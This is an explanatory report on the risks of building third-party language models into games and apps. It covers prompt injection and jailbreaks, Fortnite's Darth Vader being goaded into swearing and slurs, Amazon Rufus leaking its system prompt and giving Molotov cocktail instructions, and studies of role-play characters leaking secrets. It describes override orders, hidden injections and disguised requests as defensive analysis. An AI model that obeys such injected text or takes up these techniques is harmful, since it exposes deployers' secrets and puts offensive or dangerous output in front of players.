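# Security risks of building third-party language models into games and consumer apps

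## How another company's language model comes to run inside a game or app

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A handful of companies train the most capable models and sell access to them, and many games, shopping apps, websites and toys now use these models. The model provider is the company that trains the model and sells access to it, and the deployer is the company that builds it into its own product for the public. The public talks to an embedded model, which is a general-purpose language model working inside something much narrower, such as a shop assistant, a talking toy or a non-player character (NPC), a game character controlled by software.

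The model's narrow role comes mostly from the deployer's instructions. A model that plays a village shopkeeper can usually also write computer code, translate a contract and discuss chemistry, because the deployer has only told it to act as a shopkeeper and has not removed its other abilities.

*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 research papers on game characters that use language models. In the most common design, which appeared in 24 of the papers, the game's software combines a persona, the recent conversation, the state of the game world and some rules into a single prompt, sends it to one model, and gets back a line of dialogue or an action. Developers can add this to an ordinary game engine through an API, the interface by which one company's software calls another's.

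### One question to a shopkeeper

Suppose a player walks up to a shopkeeper and asks, aloud, whether he has a sword that works on trolls and what it costs.

The player alone decides what to say and can type or speak anything, in any language, whereas a scripted game offers a menu of three or four lines.

The game client, the part of the game that runs on the player's own console or computer, receives the player's question. The deployer wrote the client, but because it runs on the player's machine, a determined player can change what it sends. The amount of work the client does therefore matters. In Roblox's *Generate text*, a guide for people who build games on that platform, the client script takes the player's input and shows the reply, while a script on the server makes the request to the model.

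An app that accepts speech also has to convert it into a form the model can process. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes three options: one voice model that handles everything, a continuous conversation with a separate system behind it, or a chain of stages that the deployer controls individually. A chain gives the deployer the text of both the question and the answer, which it can check before the user hears a reply.

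The client normally sends the question to the deployer's server. The server holds the key that identifies the deployer to the provider, and the provider bills the deployer for every request made with that key. The server is the best place for the deployer to control who can ask questions, how often and at what length. Some voice products bypass the server for the conversation itself. For example, a code sample from OpenAI connects the player's browser directly to the model, using a short-lived key that the deployer's server issues.

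A fourth party often sits between the app and the model provider. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 plugins that put chatbots on websites, ten of which route every question through the plugin maker's own service. The plugin maker then manages the key and the connection to the provider, while the website owner fills in a dashboard. Game platforms can play the same role. On Roblox, the game's maker writes the character's instructions and the platform caps the number of requests, initially at 100 a minute. In Fortnite, Epic Games adds its own safety layers to whatever the makers of player-built islands write.

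The provider receives much more text than the player's question. The context is all the text a model receives before it writes its next reply, and software reassembles it for every turn. It begins with the system prompt, the deployer's hidden instructions, which set the model's role and limits. Roblox's example describes a talking beaver who ends every statement by mentioning the dam he has to get back to. Google Cloud's *Use system instructions* describes a music historian who must answer any question on another subject with "That is beyond my knowledge." The earlier turns of the conversation follow, then facts from the game (the shopkeeper's stock, the price of 50 gold, how much the player is carrying), and finally the question about trolls. Of the 42 papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed, 29 included facts about the game world in the context and 25 included recent conversation. Six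 searched a store of documents or skills and added whatever matched, a method called retrieval-augmented generation that website chatbots use heavily.

Several people's writing ends up in the context, even though the deployer or its intermediary nominally controls this step. The context includes the player's past questions, along with any names, signs or messages written by other players that appear in the game facts.

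The provider controls what happens next. Its system splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces a reply one token at a time. The provider has decided how to train the model and what it should refuse, and may add instructions that the deployer never sees. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, provides for such instructions. A deployer can avoid some of this control by running a model whose files the provider has released, as four of the 42 NPC papers did on local machines, but the provider's training still shapes how that model behaves.

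Filters may block the model's reply before it goes back to the game or app, and the provider and deployer share control over them. On Google Cloud, the deployer cannot change the filters against child sexual abuse material and recited copyrighted text, but can choose how readily others block sexual, hateful, harassing or dangerous content. These adjustable filters check only the model's replies, not the prompts. A deployer that wants more protection can put further checks around the model, but each adds expense and delay. Games need fast replies, and Mian and colleagues found that the cloud-hosted models in their papers, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, took between 2.6 and 15 seconds to respond, compared with the sub-second standard common in writing on game design. Those models are now old and response times have probably improved, but every extra check still adds to the wait.

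The deployer's software then parses the reply. In 33 of the 42 papers, the developers asked for structured output, a reply in a fixed format that the software reads and acts on. One field might hold the shopkeeper's line and another an instruction to open the shop window. A speech synthesiser, which may belong to the deployer, the provider or another company, turns the line into audio. The client plays it to the player and, in some multiplayer games, to everyone nearby, after which nobody can retract it.

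### Who is speaking

The context mixes text from parties who deserve very different amounts of trust, so providers give each message a message role, a label that shows the model who the message comes from and how much authority it has. OpenAI ranks its roles as follows, all below a set of its own fixed rules that no message can override.

| Role | Who writes the message | Authority |
|---|---|---|
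| System | OpenAI | Overrides deployer and user |
| Developer | The deployer | Holds unless it conflicts with OpenAI's rules or system messages |
| User | The player, or software passing data along | Holds unless it conflicts with anything above |
| Assistant | The model, in its earlier replies | None |
| Tool | A program, such as a web search | None, unless a higher instruction grants some |

The names are a trap for newcomers. OpenAI keeps "system" for itself and files the deployer's system prompt under "developer", while in many other interfaces the deployer's instructions carry the "system" label. Google Cloud gives them a separate field and calls the model's own role "model". The term system prompt ordinarily means the deployer's instructions, whatever label they travel under. (OpenAI revised its rules in August 2026, but the changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list concern other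 matters, such as conversations with teenagers.)

Software assigns each message its role, and the model cannot independently check that the role is correct or that a separate end user exists. OpenAI, for example, lets a deployer send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that no model wrote.

### Why a system prompt is weaker than code

Even correct labels are less effective than their ranking suggests. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form that expects a name or an address, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the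 command and the data to the database separately, so that nothing in the data can become a command.

Language models do not separate instructions from data. The deployer's instructions, the price list, the player's question and the role labels all reach the model as tokens in one sequence, which it uses to predict the next token. Providers train their models to give more weight to text under the higher labels. This training helps, but it produces only a learned tendency. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the role a model treats a passage as having depends more on the passage's style than on its label.

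If the game's code sets the sword's price at 50 gold, nothing in the conversation will change it, because the code that takes the player's money does not process sentences. If the price is only in the system prompt, the model will probably quote 50 gold and will probably stick to it when the player haggles, but the deployer has no guarantee. In a similar example, OpenAI says that a car dealer's chatbot should decline when a user orders it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its models in actual use do not yet fully match it. Google Cloud tells customers that system instructions can be highly effective, but that the model may not follow them and motivated attackers may get around them.

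David C goes further and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He argues from how the models work and offers no measurements. Better training could make successful attacks rarer without refuting his argument. For deployers, the argument implies that code outside the model should prevent anything that must never happen, while the rest can be left to the system prompt.

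Most research on game characters has not taken that route. Of the 42 papers, 37 relied on a persona or role in the system prompt to control the character's behavior, and only two built a working safeguard that operates during play. More than half of the papers describe simulations or autonomous agents without an ordinary player, so these counts are better evidence of how researchers work than of how commercial games are built.

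### Whose limits an attacker breaks

Attacks on these systems include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its provider's limits, and prompt injections, which make a model depart from the deployer's instructions.

If the player talks the shopkeeper into explaining how to build a bomb, that is a jailbreak. OpenAI's 2026 account of its approach to the Model Spec uses the same request to illustrate a hard limit, which the deployer cannot lift. Getting the shopkeeper to do Python homework breaks only the deployer's rule that the character talk about swords, since the provider lets the same model write Python for other customers. This is a prompt injection, specifically task hijacking, which means getting an embedded model to do work outside its product's purpose. One message can do both, for instance by first persuading the model to drop the character and then asking about the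 bomb.

Kaya and colleagues make the same distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections, based on the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves two parties, a provider and an untrusted user. A prompt injection adds a deployer between the provider and the untrusted party, which can be either the user or an outside source of text.

An injection is direct if the user types or speaks it, and indirect if it arrives in content the model processes for some other reason. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The applicant never uses the recruiter's system. In a game, the hidden line could be in another player's name or on a sign. Mian and colleagues list such in-game text as an attack route that none of their 42 papers had dealt with.

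The distinction determines how much help a deployer can expect from the provider. Providers have strong reasons of their own to stop their models from giving bomb-making instructions. They also train models to respect a deployer's purpose. OpenAI, for example, wants a recipe app's assistant to decline a question about sports news even if the system prompt does not mention sport. But a harmless, off-topic answer does the provider little damage, and filters against dangerous content are not designed to stop a correct piece of Python.

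### What a deployer stands to lose, and how much

An embedded model can produce offensive or dangerous output, which the public will hear from the deployer's own character. It can leak secrets from its context, such as the system prompt or customer data. People can steal computation by using the product as a free general assistant, adding to a bill that may already be large. Mian and colleagues estimate that a million daily players with 50 exchanges each would generate 50 million requests a day. If the model's replies trigger actions, an attacker can cause unwanted ones, and David C puts the worst case at whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Finally, players' conversations can leak because they pass through the deployer, the provider and any intermediary, all of which may keep them.

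How serious these risks become depends largely on exposure and attacker reach. Exposure is the share of the underlying model's abilities and hidden context that a user can access. Attacker reach covers how many people can try to misuse the model, how often they can try, what it costs them, and how many others see or hear the result.

A model's exposure and the number of people who might attack it vary separately. In one design that Mian and colleagues describe, a model writes several versions of each line of dialogue before the game's release, and a simple algorithm picks among them during play. Players can't reach the model, however many of them there are, because it doesn't run during the game. A full-strength assistant in an internal tool for a dozen employees is almost fully exposed, but few people could exploit it. A free game that lets players speak freely to a live model has both high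 exposure and many potential attackers. In one study from the same review, players of the detective game *Vaudeville* jailbroke its characters and shared working methods, so others could repeat a trick once it had succeeded.

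## Fortnite's AI characters, from Darth Vader to player-made islands

Fortnite is a free online game in which players fight alone or in small squads. On 16 May 2025 its maker, Epic Games, added a Darth Vader character that players could recruit to their squad and talk to through a microphone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and a speech model from ElevenLabs read them out in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, with his family's permission. Disney, which owns Star Wars, spoke of bringing that voice to millions of players.

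A year later Epic gave a similar tool to the people who build their own games inside Fortnite. The company has tried both controlling one famous character itself and letting other people write any number of characters.

### The morning of 16 May

According to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), the update went live at 7 am Eastern time. By 8:30, a clip was circulating in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while asking what food he was eating. Vader replied, "'Freaking, fucking'—such vulgarity does not become you." About 40 minutes later, another user posted a clip of Vader saying a homophobic slur, apparently after a player asked him for British slang for cigarettes.

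Epic's response suggests the second clip is probably unedited, although GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) warned that someone might have edited it. The official Fortnite account wrote that Vader had been replying to a prompt about "carcinogens", and that Epic had released a hotfix (a small correction to a live game) meant to stop him from responding that way. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) also reported racist slurs.

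Epic told a reporter that it had sent a hotfix for the swearing within 30 minutes of the incident. Its public announcement came at 11:19, nearly three hours after the clip began to spread, but Epic could have made the fix well before announcing it. If Epic's figure is right, the fix was in place by about 9 am, some ten minutes before the clip with the slur appeared. The player may have recorded that clip before the fix, but the slur still needed a separate hotfix.

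### What was supposed to stop him

Epic described three layers of protection to Game File for *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. Google's model came with safety settings that a customer can adjust. Epic added system instructions for the character and built filters to prevent replies that broke Fortnite's community rules or might harm players.

Hypex, a prominent leaker of Fortnite material, posted what may be Vader's instructions, including a rule to "never say or repeat any offensive word". Yet when Loserfruit swore at him, he repeated the word while telling her off. The language model had to play a stern, formal character who disapproves of bad language, and people who disapprove of a word often quote it. The persona therefore made the quotation likely, and the instruction, if genuine, was too weak to prevent it.

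Gemini's safety settings probably wouldn't have blocked the line either, because a rebuke that quotes a swear word doesn't fit well into any of their categories.

That left Epic's own filters. Vader said "fucking", and a filter that looks for exact words can block "fuck" but miss "fucking". Epic has not publicly explained whether this is why the word got through.

The leak is itself a small security failure. Game File reports that someone who looked through the game's AI code found a list of forbidden subjects, including politics, human trafficking and negative body image. At least part of the character's instructions therefore seems to have been stored on players' machines, where anyone with the right skills could read it without tricking Vader into revealing it.

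Epic also discouraged players from repeatedly trying to make Vader break his instructions. He would eventually leave the squad, and the player could not recruit him again in that session. This limits how many phrasings a player can try in a row, but it does not stop an attempt that works early, and the player can try again in another session.

### Why a fix for one word doesn't go far

Epic did not describe its hotfixes in detail. If the first one added "fucking" to a list of blocked words, it would usefully stop Vader from saying that word, whatever the prompt. But it would not block the slur, which players got him to say through its harmless meaning. Blocking the slur too would still leave all the other words a player might think of.

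Some of the tricks used no forbidden words. PC Gamer found evidence that players could also trick Vader with the joke name "Mike Hawk", which looks innocent in writing but sounds obscene when spoken. A second model turned Vader's text replies into speech, so a filter that checked only the text would probably have missed the joke. PinkNews mentions a clip in which he referred to "a Diddy party", an allusion to the allegations that a rapper was then facing in court. A filter would have to recognize the allusion, because the words themselves are ordinary.

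Other replies broke no rule about language but could still have annoyed a business partner. In one clip that Game File describes, Vader stood near an officially licensed Jeep and asked a player whether the Jeep was less inspiring than expected. When the player said yes, Vader said he then saw little purpose in it. Epic does not support AI conversations on brand islands in the tool it now offers to others, and it gives no reason.

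Epic later used AI voices in a more restricted way. Brick Fanatics' *LEGO Fortnite introduces AI-voiced characters in Brick Life* describes two characters that reacted to gifts and emotes (short preset animations) but that players could not speak to. Players therefore couldn't ask them questions about topics such as British slang. This design avoids most of the problems with Vader, but it also removes most of what made him interesting. Epic may have had other reasons for choosing it.

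### Other people write the characters

In 2026 Epic returned to open conversation with a feature for islands, the games that players and outside studios build with Epic's tools and offer to other players inside Fortnite. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) announced on 16 April that island creators could try the experimental feature, named conversations, to make characters who listen, talk and respond to events in the game. Creators could test it but not yet publish anything made with it. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) then set 30 July as the date from which they could publish.

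A creator writes a personality for the character, adds as many facts as they like and chooses a voice. Epic's suggestions include a barista on a mission to shut down a competitor and a grumpy cat convinced that aliens abducted its owner. Creators can also use Verse, Epic's programming language, to add or remove prompts during play, for instance to add information about how a player is doing. The characters respond only in English. Players must have voice chat on, according to Epic Games' *Designing a Conversation in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*.

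Other players in the game normally hear both what a player says to a character and how the character replies. In *v41.20 Known Issues and Pre-Release Updates*, Epic Games listed a bug that prevented muted players from hearing other players' prompts or the characters' replies, and it planned to fix this on the day publishing opened.

Epic clears the model's session after each round. A player who has talked the barista out of her role therefore has to start again in the next round, although the same trick may well work again.

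Epic's safety layers also cover situations a creator may not have thought about. For example, if a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, the character should direct them to professional help.

### Rule 1.22 and the locked characters

Epic added rule 1.22 to its *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) on the day it released the tool. Under this rule, creators must not design a persona to give medical or mental health guidance, or to play a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion. They must not try to get around Epic's safety systems, and the persona must suit the island's content rating. Epic can punish violations with penalties up to an account ban. Epic's *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) lists no later change to the rule, so creators apparently began publishing under the same wording that had applied during the experimental phase.

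The general rules also apply to these characters. Epic's own Vader would probably have broken those rules on its first morning, because they allow occasional mild profanity but prohibit sexual expletives and all hateful language.

Rule 1.22 mainly targets characters designed to misbehave, a danger that Vader did not pose. If a creator writes a decent barista and a player gets her to say a slur, the creator has not designed her to do anything wrong. It is less clear whether Epic would penalize the creator anyway, because the same rules make creators responsible for their islands.

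Epic can catch some bad designs early. Epic Games' *More details on how we built voice reporting* mentions automated tools that help flag content in the company's island editor before publication. Such a tool could in principle scan a character's written personality, although Epic does not say whether its tools do. It could not scan conversations that haven't happened yet, or prompts that Verse code assembles during play.

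Epic keeps tighter control over its own characters. It gave 36 existing Fortnite characters ready-made voices and personas, and since 30 July it has barred creators from editing 17 of them, including Midas and Peely, a walking banana. Creators can rewrite the personalities of the rest. The lock stops creators from changing Peely in ways that would embarrass Epic, but players can still talk to Peely about anything they like, which is how the problems with Vader arose.

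Central control also means that Epic's mistakes affect every island that uses a character. When publishing opened, the locked character Red Ruin Joni introduced herself as "Helsie Midnight" because her persona contained the wrong name. Epic Games told creators that they could not correct this on their own islands and would have to wait for a fix planned for 20 August. This error was harmless, but a more serious weakness in a persona would also appear on every island that used the character, although Epic could repair it everywhere at once.

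### Children, and how much anyone can talk

A single parental control covers voice and written communication with AI features in all of Epic's products. Parents can turn it on from Fortnite's menu or through the child's account settings on the web. If the child has a Cabined Account, Epic's restricted account for younger players, a parent has to finish setting up the account first. Epic also left Vader off by default for children, and players under 13, or under their country's digital age of consent if that was higher, needed a parent's permission.

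This control is probably the strongest protection in the system for the children it covers, because it keeps them from starting conversations in which they could hear a bad reply. But Epic describes it as covering AI features in general, so a parent who wants a child to chat with Peely would apparently also be allowing characters written by strangers.

Epic has been much less specific about how much each player may talk to the characters. In July it said it would monitor capacity closely and might introduce rate limits over time to keep the islands performing well. It did not mention misuse. Game File found no sign that Epic limited conversations with Vader or charged players for them, even though, judging by Google's price list, each exchange probably cost Epic money. Epic declined to comment on the financial arrangement.

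### A gate that opens for a persuasive player

A conversation with a character on an island can change what happens in the game. In Epic's example, a player who wants to enter a tournament may have to reach a certain level and convince a character that they are worthy. If the player succeeds, the city gates open.

To do this, the creator defines a structured output, such as the status of a mission, and writes Verse code that acts on it. The code might keep the gate shut while the model reports that the guard is "not convinced" and open it when the model reports "convinced". The player never touches the code and only needs to say something that leads the model to change the value.

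In Epic's example, the condition on the player's level is more secure than the condition that the player be convincing. The game records the level, so a careful creator would have code check it. Only the model judges whether the player has been convincing, so a player might pass just by announcing that the test is over and everybody has passed. If the creator instead puts the level in the character's prompt and has the model decide on both conditions, a beginner with a good enough story could get through the gate.

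The damage in this scene is small, because players are largely meant to talk their way past the guard. Epic also suggests using structured outputs to decide when a game ends or to adjust its difficulty. In those cases, a player who fools the model could affect everyone else on the island.

### What Epic keeps, and what it finds out

Epic Games says in its current FAQ about the feature that it does not store players' audio or use it to train AI models. The same applies to transcripts, except that when a player reports a character, Epic receives a text log of the exchange and uses it to improve the safeguards. Disney described similar terms for Vader in 2025, with no storage of audio or transcripts.

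To report something an AI character says, the player opens a menu and chooses "Conversational AI" as the subject. According to Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?*, Epic's teams review these reports, and the process is separate from voice reporting, which covers what other players say. Epic prohibits creators from having a character claim to record a player's voice, because the tool cannot do so and the claim would mislead players.

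This arrangement gives players real privacy, but it leaves Epic with much less information. Epic learns what a character said mainly when someone objects and reports it. But players who get a character to swear are often delighted. Loserfruit and her squad laughed when Vader swore, and the incident became public through clips posted on social media.

Creators learn even less from the statistics Epic gives them. Epic's *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* lists two new measures: the percentage of players who talked to a character, and the average number of interactions among those who did. Neither would show the barista's author that the character had started swearing at customers. A character that players have learned to break might even look like a success, since more people would come to talk to it.

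### Whose model is it now?

The companies behind these characters have changed over time.

| Character or tool | Language model | Who runs the language model | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader, May 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 |
| Conversations, April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google, through Google Cloud | ElevenLabs, version not given |
| Conversations, current documentation | Not named | Epic | ElevenLabs V4 Turbo |

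Epic has not said publicly when or why it moved away from Google's service. The change came after 16 April, and probably after the middle of July. Epic named Gemini in April. On 16 July it was still referring creators to the April announcement for technical information, and VGC's *Fortnite has started adding AI voices to its NPCs* (2026) described the coming conversations as Gemini-powered. But Epic's July post also linked to its undated FAQ page, which may already have contained the new wording. Lower costs, shorter delays and tighter control over players' audio are all plausible motives, but no public evidence favours one over the others.

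Epic has not named the models. It calls them "self hosted LLM models" and "Epic LLM models", which shows that Epic runs them but not who trained them. Epic could have trained its own model, licensed one privately, or used one whose files another company had released, perhaps after adjusting it.

If another company trained the model, only the hosting has changed, and players are still talking to a third party's model that reflects that company's choices. If Epic trained the model from scratch, it is now both provider and deployer. In either case, Epic has taken on more of the work of keeping the characters safe, because Google's built-in filters no longer come with the service automatically. Epic says it has put safety layers and filters on top of the model, but gives few details of how they work.

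For island creators, the model is third-party whoever trained it, because another company chose it, runs it and can replace it. Some creators may have tested a character on Gemini in April and then published it on a different model. Models differ in how reliably they keep to a persona, so the earlier test is weak evidence of how the character will behave on the new model. The voice also still comes from ElevenLabs technology, and Epic does not specify whether it runs that technology itself.

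### Since publishing opened

As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no published reports of a player-made character misbehaving as Vader had. The only documented fault was Red Ruin Joni's wrong name.

This may mean that Epic's protections have improved, and the models are newer. But Vader was also a much better target. He was world-famous, he reached everybody on the same morning, and Game File described people all over the internet testing what they could make him say. Players come across island characters one island at a time. If a character like the scared carrot, another of Epic's suggestions for creators, says something vile to a few players, it may never make the news. Epic would know about it if one of those players filed a report, but it has not published figures on the reports it receives.

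## How much of the general model a narrow product exposes

Darth Vader's banter drew on a small part of what Gemini 2.0 Flash could do, and a player with a microphone had some chance of reaching the rest. This exposure covers three different things:

- abilities outside the product's purpose, such as writing Python in a shop's chat window;
- content that the provider or the deployer forbids, from bomb instructions, which nearly everybody forbids, to swearing, which matters more to Epic than to the maker of a general chatbot;
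- hidden context, meaning any text the model receives that the user isn't supposed to see, such as the system prompt, a plot secret or another customer's data.

A product can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a chatbot that refuses to write code may still repeat its system prompt to anyone who asks.

A user can reach a behavior of the general model if some input they can send produces it within the number of tries they are willing to make. Average refusal rates therefore make a product look safer than it is. If a trick works 5% of the time and the tries are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Tests give only a lower limit on exposure, because testers may have missed a better trick.

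### What a persona changes

The probability a model gives each possible next token depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and on the context. A system prompt changes only the context. The shopkeeper persona makes a line of Python a very unlikely answer to a question about swords, but the player also writes part of the context and can make Python likely again.

The deployer chooses the instructions *s*, the user chooses the input *u*, and the model draws its reply *y* from a distribution P(*y* | *s*, *u*). The deployer needs unwanted replies to be improbable for every *u* that anyone might send, but testing can only show this for the inputs somebody tried.

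In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how a persona affects a model's knowledge. They had six models play 40 real and fictional characters and questioned them about things those characters could not know, such as modern concepts for a historical figure. They asked whether the character had heard of the thing, and separately asked for a fact about it, with declining as one of five possible answers. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly denied knowledge 94% of the time but declined the factual question only 64% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 87% and 45%.

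The researchers also checked whether the models were just guessing well. They took 519 cases in which GPT-5.5, in character, had denied knowing another person or character and then correctly answered a question about them. When it played that other character instead, it answered correctly in 510 of the cases, so it had the knowledge it had denied. Multiple-choice questions encourage an answer, though, so models may reveal such knowledge less often in open conversation.

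Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well a model given a persona sticks to its job. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and listed in each what the assistant should do and what it must refuse. Then they sent the assistants exam questions unrelated to their jobs, some asked plainly and others rewritten by another model to look like requests the product normally handles.

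| Model | Legitimate questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The two best models did very well. The cheaper ones, which a free game with a large audience is more likely to use, had uneven results, and GPT-4o mini resisted disguised questions partly by refusing a third of legitimate requests. All of these models are now old, and current ones probably score higher. But a good score on this test doesn't prove that a model is safe, as Lei and colleagues point out. With a further disguise, they got both ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside the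 assistant's job.

### Rufus, and a story about McDonald's

Rufus, the shopping assistant that Amazon launched in 2024, is a well-documented real case, although the press has muddled its history.

On 9 July 2024, two researchers at the security company Lasso saw a tweet that showed Rufus answering questions unrelated to shopping, so they tested it themselves (Dror and Lanyado, 2024, *Bad Rufus*). Without using any trick, they asked how to make a Molotov cocktail and got detailed instructions, with suggestions for where to buy the materials. Rufus refused to tell them where to buy acid, but when they asked for a T-shirt and acid together, it declined to help with the T-shirt and listed shops that sold acid. When they asked for products for the perfect heist, the text of the reply was a refusal, but links to suitable products appeared underneath. The links probably came from a separate part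 of the system that the refusal did not control.

A few simple questions then brought out the system prompt and its security instructions. After that, Rufus answered questions it had previously blocked.

So Rufus failed on all three kinds of exposure within days. Tenable's *Amazon Rufus AI* reports similar results from September 2024. Rufus again revealed its system prompt, along with internal business guidelines, and gave advice on how teenagers could buy alcohol. Tenable had told Amazon on 20 August. Amazon replied that it had already identified the problem internally, but Amazon had not fixed it when Tenable published. Both security vendors gain from alarming findings, but they published screenshots and reached similar results separately.

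In spring 2026, Fast Company retold the stories of the acid and the underage drinkers and said they happened between late 2025 and early 2026. Both come from 2024, so they are poor evidence of how Rufus behaved two years later.

Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* has better evidence for that period. In March 2026 a user posted Rufus's answer to a modeling problem in robotics, and the formula in it was correct. The site's tester got Rufus to explain the differences between x86 and ARM computer processors on the first try, though a reader objected that comparing two kinds of product is what a shopping assistant is for. When asked whether the AI bubble would burst, Rufus began to answer and then stopped abruptly, as it would if a filter were checking the text while the model wrote it. The tester's other attempts failed. By then Rufus seems to have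 been harder to push off the subject of shopping, though still not reliably confined to it.

Users also argued about which model they were using. Amazon, which renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, says it uses a mixture of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova models and a custom model. If that is right, how much general capability is exposed may vary from one question to the next, because a model trained for shopping can do less outside shopping than Claude Sonnet can.

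The evidence for the McDonald's story is much weaker. In spring 2026, posts on LinkedIn, Instagram and X claimed that the company's customer-service assistant would debug Python, and one told readers to stop paying $20 a month for Claude. According to a summary on X, the claim had 1.6 million views. Fast Company noticed that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fraudulent. A nearly identical story about Chipotle's chatbot had circulated in March, and Chipotle denied it too.

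The story is best treated as probably false. The denial rests on one unnamed source, and McDonald's has an obvious interest in it, but the evidence for the story is even weaker. Anyone can edit a screenshot, and the posts offered no test that others could repeat. With Rufus, by contrast, several people working independently got the assistant off its subject on different dates. Even if the McDonald's story is false, that does not show that its assistant was secure.

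### Secrets the character is supposed to keep

Hidden context matters most when the product depends on keeping it secret. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) describes a detective game in which the player questions two suspects. Sarah committed the crime and manipulated her lover, Mark, into confessing. The player's task is to uncover this through conversation, so a player who can extract Sarah's instructions with a single message has nothing left to solve.

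In *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets* (2025), Shiomi, Lian and colleagues at Hiroshima University tried to measure how easily this happens. They invented a medieval nobleman named John and told the model in its system prompt that he had once belonged to the Shadow Council and must never reveal it. They then sent the character 30 handwritten prompts, including direct questions, reassurances and orders to ignore his instructions. They counted three of the replies (10%) as leaks.

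The three examples are less clear than the count. Asked who he really worked for, John replied that he sought the Council's knowledge "for the good of all". Told to say that he had been a member, he exclaimed that he couldn't believe the *player* had been one. Told to pretend it was a dream and confess, he said he had heard whispers about the Council. The first and third replies reveal that such a group exists, since the player had not mentioned it. But John never plainly confesses his own membership, and only the first reply comes close.

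The model was also small, with 3.8 billion parameters, compressed to run on an ordinary computer. A larger model would probably follow the instruction to keep quiet more reliably, though it might also understand a clever request that this one didn't. Each prompt was a separate conversation of one turn, so the test doesn't cover a player who spends half an hour flattering John, catching him in contradictions and returning to the subject. A result of 3 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%, even if the 30 prompts were a fair sample of what players try, which is unknown. The experiment shows that an explicit order to keep a secret can fail on a small model, but a game studio can't use it to estimate how often its own characters will reveal secrets.

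It also lacked a comparison without the trick, and John might have mentioned the Council now and then anyway. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) addresses that problem. In its scenes, the model plays a character who is present when other people say where an object is hidden, but who cannot hear them or does not speak their language. The game data given to the model includes their words, marked as something the character couldn't hear or understand. A companion then asks about those words.

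Each scene is paired with another that differs only in the object and its hiding place. Zhang counts how often replies mention a detail from their own scene, then subtracts how often they mention the matching detail from the paired scene. The subtraction cancels out lucky guesses, so any remaining difference must come from the hidden text.

Across 11 models whose files are publicly available, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in a foreign language and 72 for speech out of earshot. The characters gave the secret away in answer to an ordinary question, without being attacked, even though when asked out of character, most of the models could correctly say that the character had not heard or understood it. In a related test, the models repeated private messages to other people at a rate of 72 points.

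Most of the commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 at or below about 5, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36 in one condition. But some of the low scores depended on details that a developer might change without considering the effect. When Zhang altered the layout of the scene, the character description, the system prompt and the question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points. A studio that reorganizes its game data after testing its characters would need to test them again.

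### Making less of the model reachable

The surest way to protect a secret is to leave it out of the context. Zhang tested this by replacing each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." The average leak across four kinds of secret fell from about 61 points to zero, and the characters still used what they were allowed to know. Deleting the event also stopped the leak, but the characters then mentioned its visible part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100%. Having the models filter the information themselves worked worse because they also removed what was permitted.

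This makes more work for the developer, because the game's software has to track who knows what and someone has to write the version each character sees. It also works better for some secrets than others. A bystander doesn't need to know where the mirror is hidden, but Sarah has to lie about a crime she committed, and a convincing lie has to take account of the truth. The developer could give her a cover story and add the confession only after the game's code records that the player has found the decisive evidence. Until then, she can't let slip a half-truth or a telling detail unless someone has written it for her. The developer also can't withhold what the model learned in training, which probably includes the culprit's identity if the game is based on a famous detective novel.

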